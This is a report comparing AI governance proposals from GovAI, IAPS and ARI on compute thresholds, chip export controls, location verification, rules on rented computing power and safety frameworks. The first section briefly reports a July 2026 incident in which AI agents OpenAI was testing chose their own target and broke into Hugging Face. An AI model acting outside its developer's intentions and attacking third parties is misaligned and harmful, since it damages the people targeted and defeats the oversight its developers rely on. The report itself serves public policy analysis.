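# Incremental AI governance proposals from GovAI, IAPS and Americans for Responsible Innovation

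## The three organisations and what they ask for

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) are non-profits that work on AI governance, meaning the laws, company practices and international agreements that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. GovAI is a research and training institute in London with a growing presence in Washington. IAPS is a think tank that writes recommendations mainly for US officials, and ARI is an advocacy group that lobbies for legislation. All three want more oversight of the most capable AI systems, and most of their proposals would apply while companies keep building those systems. Other groups think this is too little and ask for a pause in AI development.

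"Incremental" is an outsider's label for this approach. IAPS calls for "a comprehensive set of policies", ARI for "thoughtful, targeted policies", and GovAI describes its mission as helping decision-makers through the transition to a world with advanced AI. The label is still useful for measures that add oversight while development continues, but it does not mean that the measures are small.

### Basic terms

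A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, so the models that qualify change as the technology advances. The newest examples in IAPS's *2025 Year in Review* (2025) were Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, and their developers have since replaced all three.

Companies train such models with very large amounts of compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply. Training compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Legislators can set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. This is practical because a company can estimate the compute for a training run in advance, well before it knows what the finished model can do. Export controls, the limits that governments put on selling advanced chips and related technology abroad, also target compute.

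A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help to make a biological weapon. A test score alone does not give a level of risk, and Luca Righetti, then a researcher at GovAI, developed one way to estimate risk from capability. He considered a scenario in which AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also enabled them to plan an attack. He estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, equivalent to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) summarises the estimate. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the work and arrived at similar medians, with wide uncertainty.

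A safety framework is a document in which a developer states which risks it tests for, at what level of risk it must act, and how. Assurance means having someone other than the developer check that the framework is adequate and that the developer follows it.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Misuse is a separate problem, since a well-aligned model could still help a criminal who asks. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts a large online library of AI models. IAPS calls this the first known case of an AI system acting outside its developer's intentions, picking its own target and carrying out an attack from start to finish.

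A general pause would stop every developer from building more capable AI systems, whatever tests of a particular system show. A conditional halt stops one developer's training, internal use or release in response to evidence about a particular system.

### How the organisations work

Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at Oxford, founded GovAI in 2018 within the university's Future of Humanity Institute. GovAI traces its origins to a 2016 research group at Yale. It became a non-profit outside the university in 2021. For part of the time since then, a charity called Effective Ventures held legal authority over it, according to an older GovAI page, *Conflict of Interest*. 2025 was GovAI's first full year of complete independence. Its spending almost doubled that year, to $11.9 million, and it ended the year with 40 full-time staff. Ben Garfinkel leads it. Its philanthropic funders are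 Coefficient Giving (a large funder of AI safety work, formerly called Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy, and donors on two giving platforms.

GovAI exerts much of its influence through direct contact with the people who write rules. Markus Anderljung, its director of policy and research, served as a vice-chair in drafting the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which details how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act. GovAI researchers comment on companies' safety frameworks, and GovAI lends staff to the British government and the OECD. Training is the other large part of its work. Its three-month fellowships drew about 18,000 applications in 2025 (GovAI gives the number of fellows as 74 in one passage and 81 in another). Some of that year's fellows went on to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier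 models, and others to Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose models the institute tests.

GovAI leaves policy positions to its researchers. Its annual report credits every paper to named authors and sets out no policies that the institute supports as a body. For example, it says that "a GovAI researcher" described regulatory supervision of AI developers as potentially a good approach. The closest GovAI came to taking a position was its response to a request for information from the White House's science office. *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* called for rules specific to frontier models, and GovAI presented it as its own response, but it was still signed by four researchers, including Schuett and Anderljung. A GovAI paper therefore shows its authors' views, which other GovAI researchers may not share.

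IAPS, by contrast, makes recommendations in its own name. The research organisation Rethink Priorities launched it to reduce risks from the development and deployment of frontier AI, according to Rethink Priorities' *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*. It now emphasises national security. IAPS's *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI* describes it as a nonpartisan think tank whose work ranges from current models to potential superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan*, sent to the White House in March 2025, set out how the government could make American AI more trusted, keep rivals from gaining an edge and stay ready to adjust as AI develops. IAPS, whose executive director is Jenny Marron, credits its research with contributing to two bills: the Chip Security Act, which concerns verifying where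 chips are, and Stop Stealing Our Chips, which concerns a whistleblower programme. It calls intellectual independence a core value and publishes a funding policy, though its home page names no donors.

ARI exists to persuade legislators. Brad Carson and Eric Gastfriend founded it in late 2023. Carson is a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma who later served as Under Secretary of the Army, and Gastfriend had run a digital health company. Carson was president of the University of Tulsa at the time, according to Roll Call's *Brad Carson's latest role puts him in the fight over AI* (2026). ARI launched publicly in March 2024, and in *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation* (2024), Carson and Gastfriend promised to advocate policies that protect the public while fostering innovation. ARI is a 501(c)(4), a type of US non-profit that may lobby freely and take some part in elections.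 It employs former aides to senators of both parties. Neil Hill Global Strategies, a Washington consulting and government affairs firm, has also registered ARI as a lobbying client.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* lists Inclusive Abundance Action, Omidyar Network, Coefficient Giving and ARI's two founders among its donors. ARI accepts no money from for-profit corporations or from entities outside the United States. Coefficient Giving, which also funds GovAI, was previously called Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support* records that it recommended $3 million over two years for ARI. GovAI leaves policy positions to its researchers, whereas ARI's leadership takes responsibility for the organisation's positions, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Team*. ARI's outside advisers,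 who include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, have no official authority over those positions.

### Brad Carson and election spending

Carson was still ARI's president in late November 2026. In August he co-led a letter asking President Trump to investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to ARI's *In the News*. He also co-founded Public First Action, a separate 501(c)(4) with far more money, which campaigns for AI safety, transparency and stronger oversight. Its network includes three political action committees (PACs), which raise and spend money on elections: one supports Republicans, one supports Democrats and one works with both parties. Citation Needed, a publication that tracks AI-related election money, names Carson as the leader of the PAC that supports Democrats.

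Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave Public First Action $20 million in early 2026. In April Anthropic was the only donor the group had disclosed, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), and federal election law does not require the group to name the others. By the end of June the group said it had raised $80 million in total, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). By its own count, Public First spent more than $63 million on the midterm elections of November 2026, and ten of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* compares that spending with at least $54 million from Leading the Future, a rival network that wants light federal regulation, and describes both networks as unabashed promoters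 of AI.

ARI's own election spending is tiny by comparison. Its committee gave $107,000 to candidates and other committees between January and 3 June 2026. ARI PAC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows no independent expenditures, meaning spending on campaigning without a candidate's involvement.

The two organisations keep separate accounts, and ARI's ban on corporate money does not bind Public First. But the ban means less because ARI's president, Carson, also helps to run Public First, which took $20 million from Anthropic. ARI's requests would put new duties on Anthropic as well as on its competitors, which counts against the suspicion that the company is paying to escape regulation. However, a company can also gain from rules that it finds easier to meet than its rivals do. ARI's own *Ten Principles for AI Policy* warns policymakers against letting industry voices dominate.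 The election money shows which candidates Carson wants in Congress, but it is not evidence that Anthropic shaped what ARI asks for.

### Current requests

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) lists its requests on one page, *Our Priorities*. IAPS has a general memo, *Priorities for Frontier AI Policy*, which proposes policies intended to govern the most powerful systems across their full lifecycle, advance American leadership in AI and strengthen national resilience against AI-enabled threats. IAPS makes its specific recommendations in narrower memos on chips, cloud computing, outside evaluators and disclosure.

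GovAI has no comparable list. Several papers of 2025 in its annual report bear on the same subjects:

- Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will exceed various compute thresholds through 2028.
- McCaslin and colleagues proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests.
- Homewood and colleagues examined how outsiders could review whether companies keep to their safety frameworks.
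- Manning wrote about export controls and export promotion together.
- Wills made a case for regulatory supervision of frontier developers, and Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman proposed a flexible regulator for the UK.

| Subject | GovAI researchers | IAPS | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Forecast of models above compute thresholds (Kumar and Manning) | A federal rule on renting advanced chips through the cloud, with steps for escalation | Identity checks on cloud customers; reports from large data centres |
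| Capability tests | Reporting standard for chemical and biological tests (McCaslin and colleagues) | Evaluators inside companies, under contracts that make their findings credible | Mandatory tests of advanced systems for dangerous capabilities |
| Disclosure | Outside reviews of compliance with safety frameworks (Homewood and colleagues) | Reports on companies' internal use of models, and on whether a model's written reasoning can still be monitored | Reports on the largest models; a voluntary incident database; protection for whistleblowers |
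| Export controls | Analysis of controls alongside export promotion (Manning) | Measures against chip smuggling; limits on licences for Nvidia's H200 chip; tighter allied controls on chipmaking equipment | Stronger controls on chips and model weights; more money for enforcement |
| State capacity | Regulatory supervision (Wills); a flexible UK regulator (Ritchie and colleagues) | Federal pilots of AI-driven security testing; a US–China channel for reporting incidents | A legal basis for CAISI; more money for standards work; more technical staff |
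| Power to halt | None in the annual report's account of 2025 research | None in its summaries of its memos | None on its priorities page |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model.

ARI wants Congress or a federal agency to act on each item in its column, and IAPS mostly addresses the same institutions. Several of the GovAI papers instead supply a forecast or a method. A legislator could use Kumar and Manning's numbers to choose a compute threshold, and an opponent could use them just as well to show that a threshold would soon cover too many models.

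ARI would require developers to test for dangerous capabilities, but its priorities page does not mention halting or specify any other consequence for a developer whose model is found to have them. The omission is weak evidence of ARI's view on halting, because the page is a summary and ARI published a fuller governance framework in August 2026.

A general pause would conflict with other things the groups want. ARI asks for faster permits for data centres and the energy production that AI needs, and warns against regulation heavy enough to make the United States fall behind. Marron writes of AI's growing abilities that "we want this growth to continue". Garfinkel's questions for decision-makers include how to ensure that companies develop valuable AI systems quickly and that people adopt them widely. ARI also prefers voluntary measures, such as standards and government purchasing, to mandates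 wherever voluntary measures are enough, although this is in slight tension with the mandatory tests and reports on its list.

### Stated and required premises

Whether these measures would work depends on facts about AI, and the groups state only some of these facts in a form readers can check. IAPS says that Chinese developers already rent frontier-scale American compute from cloud providers outside China. A forecasting study co-written by GovAI researchers found that language models had already passed capability thresholds that experts had not expected them to reach until after 2030.

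Other premises are unstated, but they can be found by asking whether a proposal would still achieve its purpose if a given claim were false. If it would not, the claim is a required premise. For example, ARI says its proposed identity checks on cloud customers are meant to stop hostile countries and malicious actors from using rented computers to get around export controls and train powerful models. If someone could train a dangerous model on a few hundred ordinary chips bought in a shop, the checks would not prevent it, even if every cloud provider carried them out perfectly. The proposal therefore depends on the premise that dangerous training runs need a lot of compute, a claim that does not appear on ARI's priorities page.

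Mandatory testing likewise rests on the premise that tests can reveal a dangerous capability before someone uses it. ARI's second principle rests on two premises. ARI wants the federal government to build "regulatory muscle", meaning the staff, institutions, procedures and laws for regulating AI, and to begin with existing harms such as deepfakes and biased algorithms. For this to protect anyone from graver dangers later, the government must have enough time to build that capacity, and experience with deepfakes must be of some use against, say, an AI system that attacks computer networks on its own.

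The result depends on which of a measure's purposes one tests it against. ARI intends its reporting rule for the largest models to help the federal government monitor capabilities, to pass suggestions for action to other agencies, and to reduce risk. If no agency can act on the reports in time, the rule does not reduce risk, but it still helps the government monitor capabilities. A false premise may also weaken a measure without making it useless, as when export controls delay a rival by one year instead of five.

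An organisation can make a proposal without believing the premise it requires. It may think the premise only 30% likely to hold, but support a cheap measure because it would do a lot of good if the premise held. It may also prefer something stronger but ask for what Congress might pass, or choose its arguments to suit the official who will read them. Several of ARI's requests work best if AI advances slowly enough for agencies to hire people and write rules, but this doesn't mean ARI expects slow progress. ARI argues in its first principle that nobody can say with confidence whether stagnation or "hypergrowth" lies ahead, and that policymakers should suspend judgment and choose policies that can work in a variety of scenarios.

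A group's proposals can also rest on assumptions that are in tension with its stated beliefs. IAPS warns that companies are automating AI research and development, and that this leaves less time to put safeguards in place. Yet many of its recommendations need a federal rule, an act of Congress or an agreement with allied governments before they take effect, all of which take time.

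## Controls on chips, rented computing power and large training runs

Training a frontier model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and compute, and compute is the easiest of these for a government to control. Anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them abroad in seconds, but chips are physical objects that somebody has to manufacture, ship, house and supply with electricity. A few companies design and make nearly all of the most advanced chips.

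Officials can also measure compute. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists operations per second, memory and the connections between devices as things an inspector could check. It notes that only a few companies have computing power on the scale used for frontier AI. IAPS's *Compute Policy* compares compute to oil and steel, whose production once gave countries a similar strategic advantage.

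GovAI helped turn these observations into policy. Microsoft and some policy researchers had already suggested that cloud companies check their customers, and ChinaTalk's *Can BIS Control the Cloud* credits GovAI with working out how they could do it. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) based its proposal on the Know Your Customer rules in banking, which require banks to establish who their customers are before handling their money. The paper recommended that the US government and industry agree on a threshold of total computing operations for such a scheme, high enough to spare developers not working at the frontier.

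The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers export controls and requires a licence to send chips above a set level of performance to China. Chinese developers can still use these chips if smugglers bring them into China, if BIS licenses the sale, or if the developers rent chips located in another country. A measure that stops one of these often doesn't affect the other two.

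### Smuggling and the location of chips

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, concluded that smuggling had likely reached a scale that significantly undermined the controls. Part of its case is that China has a long history of smuggling American technology with few legal penalties, and that American chips perform better, are more plentiful and have more mature software than the chips Chinese companies can buy legally. These are good reasons to expect smuggling, but they are little help in estimating its volume.

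Enforcement can move slowly, as the best-known case shows. Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, sells Chinese companies computing power from Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres, and US officials suspect it of diverting chips to China. Singapore has investigated whether someone falsely declared the destination of servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia and perhaps onwards. According to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the US Commerce Department opened its own investigation in 2024 and requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Seventeen months later, on 23 November 2026, Commerce added the company to the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations that face special licence requirements, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November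 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

IAPS wants chips to show where they are. In the method it favours, a trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. The chip signs the reply with a cryptographic key, so that another machine cannot answer in its place. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets an upper limit on the distance:

distance ≤ (speed of light × round-trip time) ÷ 2

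IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* assesses a method that estimates how far a chip is from a server by timing its response. A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds is at most 600 kilometres away. From Shanghai, some 3,800 kilometres away, the response would take at least 25 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the response, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot speed it up. The paper therefore rated the method as harder to fool than GPS, though much less precise. It judged a software-only version feasible in the near future and relatively cheap.

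Location checks reveal little while a chip is in transit or in a warehouse, and they don't work at all on a chip that isn't connected to a network. IAPS suggests combining them with a central registry of chips. If a registered chip stopped responding, an inspector would at least know which buyer to visit.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar 2026) compares several checks that the government could introduce within about a year. Visits to data centres work well but take a lot of labour. Video tours cost less, but a dishonest operator could stage one or fake the footage with AI. Avellar suggests using delay-based checks routinely and sending inspectors or asking for video when something looks wrong. In Avellar's view, the checks only need to make evasion more expensive, not impossible.

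Somebody still has to follow up suspicious results, and BIS has a small budget and outdated technology. The administration requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar thinks that would not be enough even if Congress granted it. ARI also wants more money for BIS, and Erich Grunewald of IAPS and Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation made the same request in a blog post, *Spreadsheets vs. Smugglers*. IAPS has also proposed that BIS accredit private auditors, so that enforcement could grow without a matching increase in government staff.

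Congress has not yet made location checks compulsory. At the end of November 2026, lawmakers were trying to add provisions from bills including the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. Nvidia has announced that it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips.

### Licensed sales

Location checks don't address sales that the government approves. Until January 2026, BIS by default refused licences for advanced AI chips going to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for some of them, including Nvidia's H200, which is less advanced than the company's Blackwell and Rubin chips. A chip qualifies if its total processing performance (TPP), a measure of speed in the export rules, is below 21,000 and it moves data to and from memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes a second.

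The policy, as published in the Federal Register, limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what the seller has shipped to customers for use in the United States. Exporters must certify that the sales will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American customers. Buyers must screen the people who use the chips remotely.

IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* cites an estimate that the 50% rule would allow about 900,000 H200-equivalents at first, and IAPS expects the limit to rise by 150,000 each quarter before levelling off. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, estimates that China produces between 227,400 and 606,400 comparable chips a year. The initial allowance would equal one and a half to four years of that output, which IAPS summarises as "about 2 years". IAPS also warns of "millions" of chips reaching China, but at 150,000 a quarter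 the limit would take almost two years to reach two million, even if it didn't level off first. A total in the millions is more plausible if the US government also allows exports of Blackwell and Rubin chips, which no law prevented when IAPS wrote the paper.

IAPS thinks most of the conditions on exporting H200 chips to China are reasonable, but almost none can be enforced. BIS cannot see chip factories' order books, so it has to rely on what exporters tell it about diverted capacity. It cannot switch off an H200 once the chip is in China, and a buyer that already has hundreds of thousands of chips may not care about losing the next shipment. IAPS quotes a description of BIS enforcement as running on "Google searches and Microsoft Excel". The government would also collect a 25% fee, which IAPS estimates could raise at most $6.75 billion, or 0.13% of annual federal tax revenue.

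Licensing records released in November 2026 show that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, close to IAPS's estimate of the initial allowance. Lau and colleagues report that Tencent had approval for 150,000 and Alibaba for 75,000, and that both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. The approvals support IAPS's fear that officials would allow large-scale sales, but they do not show whether officials could enforce the conditions afterwards.

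IAPS asks the government to limit H200 licences. The revised AI OVERWATCH Act, which could also be added to the defence bill, would go further and permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. A statutory ban would also stop an administration from relaxing the policy on its own, as the current one did in January.

### Rented computing power

A developer that cannot buy a chip may be able to rent one. It could send code and data over the internet to a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and do the training run there. A location check would not detect this, because the chip would still be where its owner said it was.

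Southeast Asian countries quickly moved up the ranks of advanced AI chip importers as the United States tightened its controls on China, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* cites reports that Chinese companies may be renting the equivalent of 670,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would raise China's total access to advanced compute by about 60%. If those reports are right, Chinese developers have gained far more computing power from renting than from the H200 licences, under which no chips had shipped by May.

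For years BIS held that its powers did not cover cloud services, because a provider that rents out computing power ships nothing to the customer. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority over these services. The House of Representatives passed the bill 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), and a Senate version was still pending when IAPS wrote its brief.

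IAPS's main criticism of the Senate version is that it covers only infrastructure-as-a-service, in which a customer rents bare machines and installs everything on them. It omits platform-as-a-service, in which the provider also manages the software the customer uses to build a model. A Chinese developer could therefore train the same model on the same chips by choosing a managed platform. IAPS recommends adding platforms.

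BIS acted without waiting for Congress. Since 19 November 2026, its new rule has required a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that will give access to more than 12 million TPP in total to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. About 570 chips just under January's limit of 21,000 TPP would reach that total. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule adds together linked data centres that share workloads, and it can cover chips installed years ago if their owner starts renting them to such a company.

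Existing providers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers are Chinese-owned and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts many buyers with American headquarters, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

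The new rule includes much of what IAPS wanted. IAPS had recommended a cloud compute rule together with a framework for escalating restrictions, and in another memo, *How to Secure Advanced U.S. Chips*, it asks the government to prohibit all remote access to controlled chips. The rule still allows rentals below 12 million TPP without a licence. A customer might therefore avoid the requirement by renting small amounts from several unconnected data centres, although splitting a training run across distant sites is technically harder than running it in one place.

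Using a false identity is a simpler way to evade the rule. Avellar recommends software that searches company filings for hidden Chinese ownership, and says similar checks could help cloud providers test whether a customer's stated purpose fits its business. These searches work best before a sale, and exporters cannot rely on them to monitor what customers do later.

The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed a new law, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says BIS seems to be claiming wider authority in the rule than it had before. BIS now maintains that a rule from October 2023 already barred companies from renting out such chips to Chinese companies, but its earlier advice makes that position awkward to defend. If a court found that BIS had exceeded its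 powers, the Act would supply the missing authority, so there is still a case for passing it.

Chinese companies could also rent computing power inside the United States. Carnegie Endowment (2026) warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage them to rent from American ones, and favoured the Remote Access Security Act because it covers both. BIS's November rule concentrates on foreign data centres. ARI has asked for identity checks by US-based cloud providers, which would address rentals in the United States. An earlier Commerce Department proposal would have required such checks by these providers and their foreign resellers. Identity checks alone don't forbid a rental, but without them a provider may not know that it has a Chinese customer.

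### ARI's threshold for large training runs

Export controls limit who can use advanced chips, whereas a compute threshold determines which developers have legal duties at home. ARI's August 2026 governance blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would impose duties only on developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10^26 FLOP and have also spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. ARI intends this to cover only a handful of companies.

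Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about what an H100 achieves in practice, and costs $2 an hour to rent.

- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days.
- 30,000 chips would finish the run in about 96 days.
- 2.9 million chip-days are about 69 million chip-hours, which cost about $139 million.

A single run of this size would therefore meet both conditions. If computing became more than about 28% cheaper, the run would cost less than $100 million, and a developer that trained one model a year at 10^26 FLOP and did no other training would have no duties under ARI's plan.

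The example also shows that BIS's November rule applies to projects far smaller than frontier training runs, while ARI's threshold excludes those projects. A customer with chips at the rule's limit of 12 million TPP would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

A company can hide a training run more easily than it can hide 30,000 chips. ARI also wants large data centres to report to the government, which would let officials compare a developer's account of its training with the computing power it had available. Without such reports, the government would depend largely on developers to say when they had crossed the threshold.

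The harder problem is that 10^26 FLOP will train a more capable model in a few years than it does today, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. ARI acknowledges that this makes compute "an imperfect proxy for capability". The table extends the example, assuming the same chip speed and price.

| Training run | Compute | Chips for a 96-day run | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
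| At ARI's threshold | 10^26 FLOP | 30,000 | $139 million |
| Equal capability after a tenfold gain in efficiency | 10^25 FLOP | 3,000 | $14 million |
| Ten times the threshold | 10^27 FLOP | 300,000 | $1.4 billion |

After a tenfold gain in efficiency, a developer could spend $14 million to match a model that is covered today, and would meet neither condition. The largest companies can also keep increasing their spending, so a fixed threshold would catch more and more models that are no longer at the frontier. Kumar and Manning forecast for GovAI that between 45 and 148 models would have passed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. They also considered a threshold that moves with the largest training run and covers every model within a factor of ten of it, which would catch a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year. The number of developers covered would grow more slowly than the number of models,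 because one company may train many of them, and ARI's spending test would exclude some developers.

ARI would require the regulator to review the compute threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities, with technical help from CAISI. Review is necessary, but ARI does not say clearly whether the threshold should rise or fall. It wants coverage to stay "focused on the frontier itself", which suggests raising the threshold as the biggest companies train larger models. But its reason for the review is that models trained with less compute may match today's frontier, which suggests lowering it. Raising the threshold would keep the number of regulated companies small, but models with today's dangerous capabilities would fall below it as they came to need less compute. If the regulator lowered the threshold to keep covering those models, it would have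 to supervise many more developers. A capability-based definition would avoid the choice, but the regulator could not apply it until a developer had trained the model.

Companies also use compute after training. A model can solve harder problems if its developer lets it reason for longer, or runs many copies and keeps the best answer. None of this counts towards the 10^26 FLOP threshold, so two models with identical training could differ greatly in what they can do. The 2023 proposal for customer checks left such use outside its scope but mentioned it as a possible target for later rules. The trend weakens ARI's threshold, because more of a system's ability comes from compute that the threshold ignores. It tends to help export controls, since a developer with few chips would struggle to run a powerful model at scale even if somebody else had trained it.

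### Whether chips remain the bottleneck

Efficiency gains threaten export controls too, but less directly. They help both American and Chinese developers, and a developer with more chips can combine them with larger training runs. The controls could therefore preserve a lead in the best models without keeping any particular capability out of China's reach. A lead may be enough for ARI's goal of preventing China from developing and spreading advanced AI, but it isn't enough if the goal is to keep a model that can help build a biological weapon out of everyone's hands, because the second country to build such a model also creates a danger.

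Copying existing models is a faster way around the bottleneck. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) cites researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models, whose weights anyone can download, are only six to nine months behind the best closed ones. A developer can also train a smaller model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. In both cases, someone else has already done most of the computing. Chip controls can still limit how many copies of a model the follower runs, but they do most to slow a developer that is trying to be first.

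Critics also argue that the controls themselves weaken the bottleneck, because Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia have to buy from Chinese manufacturers, which gives those manufacturers the money and customers to improve. The argument is plausible, and it implies that selling H200s would keep China dependent on American technology. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) disagrees, arguing that H200 sales relieve a shortage and so give China time to complete its move to domestic chips.

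China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips was already among the reasons for the American controls, which weakens the claim that the controls caused it, though they may have sped it up. But if the Chinese government intends to replace Nvidia regardless of American policy, selling chips now would add to China's computing power without making it dependent on American chips in the long run. IAPS's main remedy is to control chipmaking equipment as well as chips. It wants allied governments to tighten their rules on this equipment, and the MATCH Act in Congress would press countries such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions. Equipment controls matter more to the long-term case for export controls than the H200 limits do, because limits on chip sales constrain China only while its own factories remain far behind.

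### What a lead would be used for

If the controls work and American developers stay a year ahead, whether that makes anyone safer depends partly on the danger in question. IAPS's case against H200 sales rests on Chinese military modernisation and competition from Chinese AI companies, and those reasons would hold even if American companies spent nothing on safety. But the lead would help prevent accidents with powerful AI only if someone used the extra time for testing, security or alignment research.

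Export controls do not require a company to use its lead to improve safety. An American company that is a year ahead of its Chinese rivals may be only weeks ahead of another American company, and it has the same reasons to hurry as before. It could spend the year building a still more capable system. Anyone who supports chip controls mainly to reduce the risk of accidents must therefore assume that a lead will improve safety, and the controls do nothing to make that true.

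ARI's blueprint offers one way to connect export controls with domestic regulation. It would impose duties on leading developers, including a duty to stop development or deployment during a dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate. Such duties would slow developers down, and legislators may accept the delay more readily if China is well behind. In that case, export controls would make domestic regulation easier to pass, and the regulation would make companies use some of the lead for safety. Either policy could pass without the other, though, and in late 2026 the United States had extensive chip controls but no federal law of the kind ARI proposes.

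The government has also shown that it will give up part of a lead for other reasons. In January it cleared the way for H200 sales, with a fee for the Treasury, and at about the same time the House voted to restrict remote access to similar chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concluded that these moves sent mixed signals about US goals. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed restricting sales to Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. A safety plan that needs a stable lead of several years is fragile if diplomacy can outweigh the controls.

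### Rivalry and concentrated power

Chip controls may also make China less willing to cooperate on AI safety. If China believes the US wants to hold it back, it has reason to distrust American proposals for joint limits and to build its own systems faster. ARI's language does nothing to ease that distrust, since its priorities page refers to preserving "America's lead in the global race for AI innovation".

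The two governments still agreed in 2026, while the chip controls were in force, to set up a channel for notifying each other about AI incidents that could affect national security. IAPS supports both the controls and the channel. This is only modest evidence that controls and cooperation can coexist, because incident reporting is far easier to agree on than a limit on development. Avellar adds that methods of checking where chips are and who uses them could later help to monitor compliance with international agreements on AI safety. China would then have to agree to the kind of inspection it now faces as the target of controls.

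The Stimson Center objects that restrictions on access give too much power to a few companies and government agencies. Its argument is mostly about AI models rather than chips. In June 2026 the White House imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models that applied to all foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew both products because compliance was too complex. The Stimson Center argues that other countries learn from such episodes not to depend on American AI, and may turn to Chinese suppliers instead. It would rather the government focus on defences against cyberattacks.

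The objection applies to chip policy where the law on rented compute is broad. The House version of the Remote Access Security Act appears to cover software used over the internet, including AI models. IAPS acknowledges that this could give BIS clear power to decide who may use those models. IAPS recommends covering rented machines and managed platforms. It does not rule out including software if Congress sets careful limits, because a clear statute could make the executive branch less reliant on powers that fit AI models badly. The House bill's safeguard is weak because it requires the Commerce Department to keep the relevant committees informed about planned rules on remote access, but not to get their approval.

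## Published safety frameworks, federal standards and outside examination

A compute threshold determines which developers have legal duties, but not what those duties are. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed three building blocks for those duties: safety standards, registration and reporting, and mechanisms to make companies comply. Markus Anderljung of GovAI was one of two corresponding authors. His 23 co-authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as Justin Bullock, now ARI's vice president of policy. ARI's governance blueprint of August 2026, to which Bullock contributed, has much the same three parts.

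The case for acting before a model's release rests on three problems. A model can have dangerous abilities that nobody expected, developers struggle to prevent misuse once the public has access, and models spread quickly. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of LLaMA, and within a week other people had posted them online.

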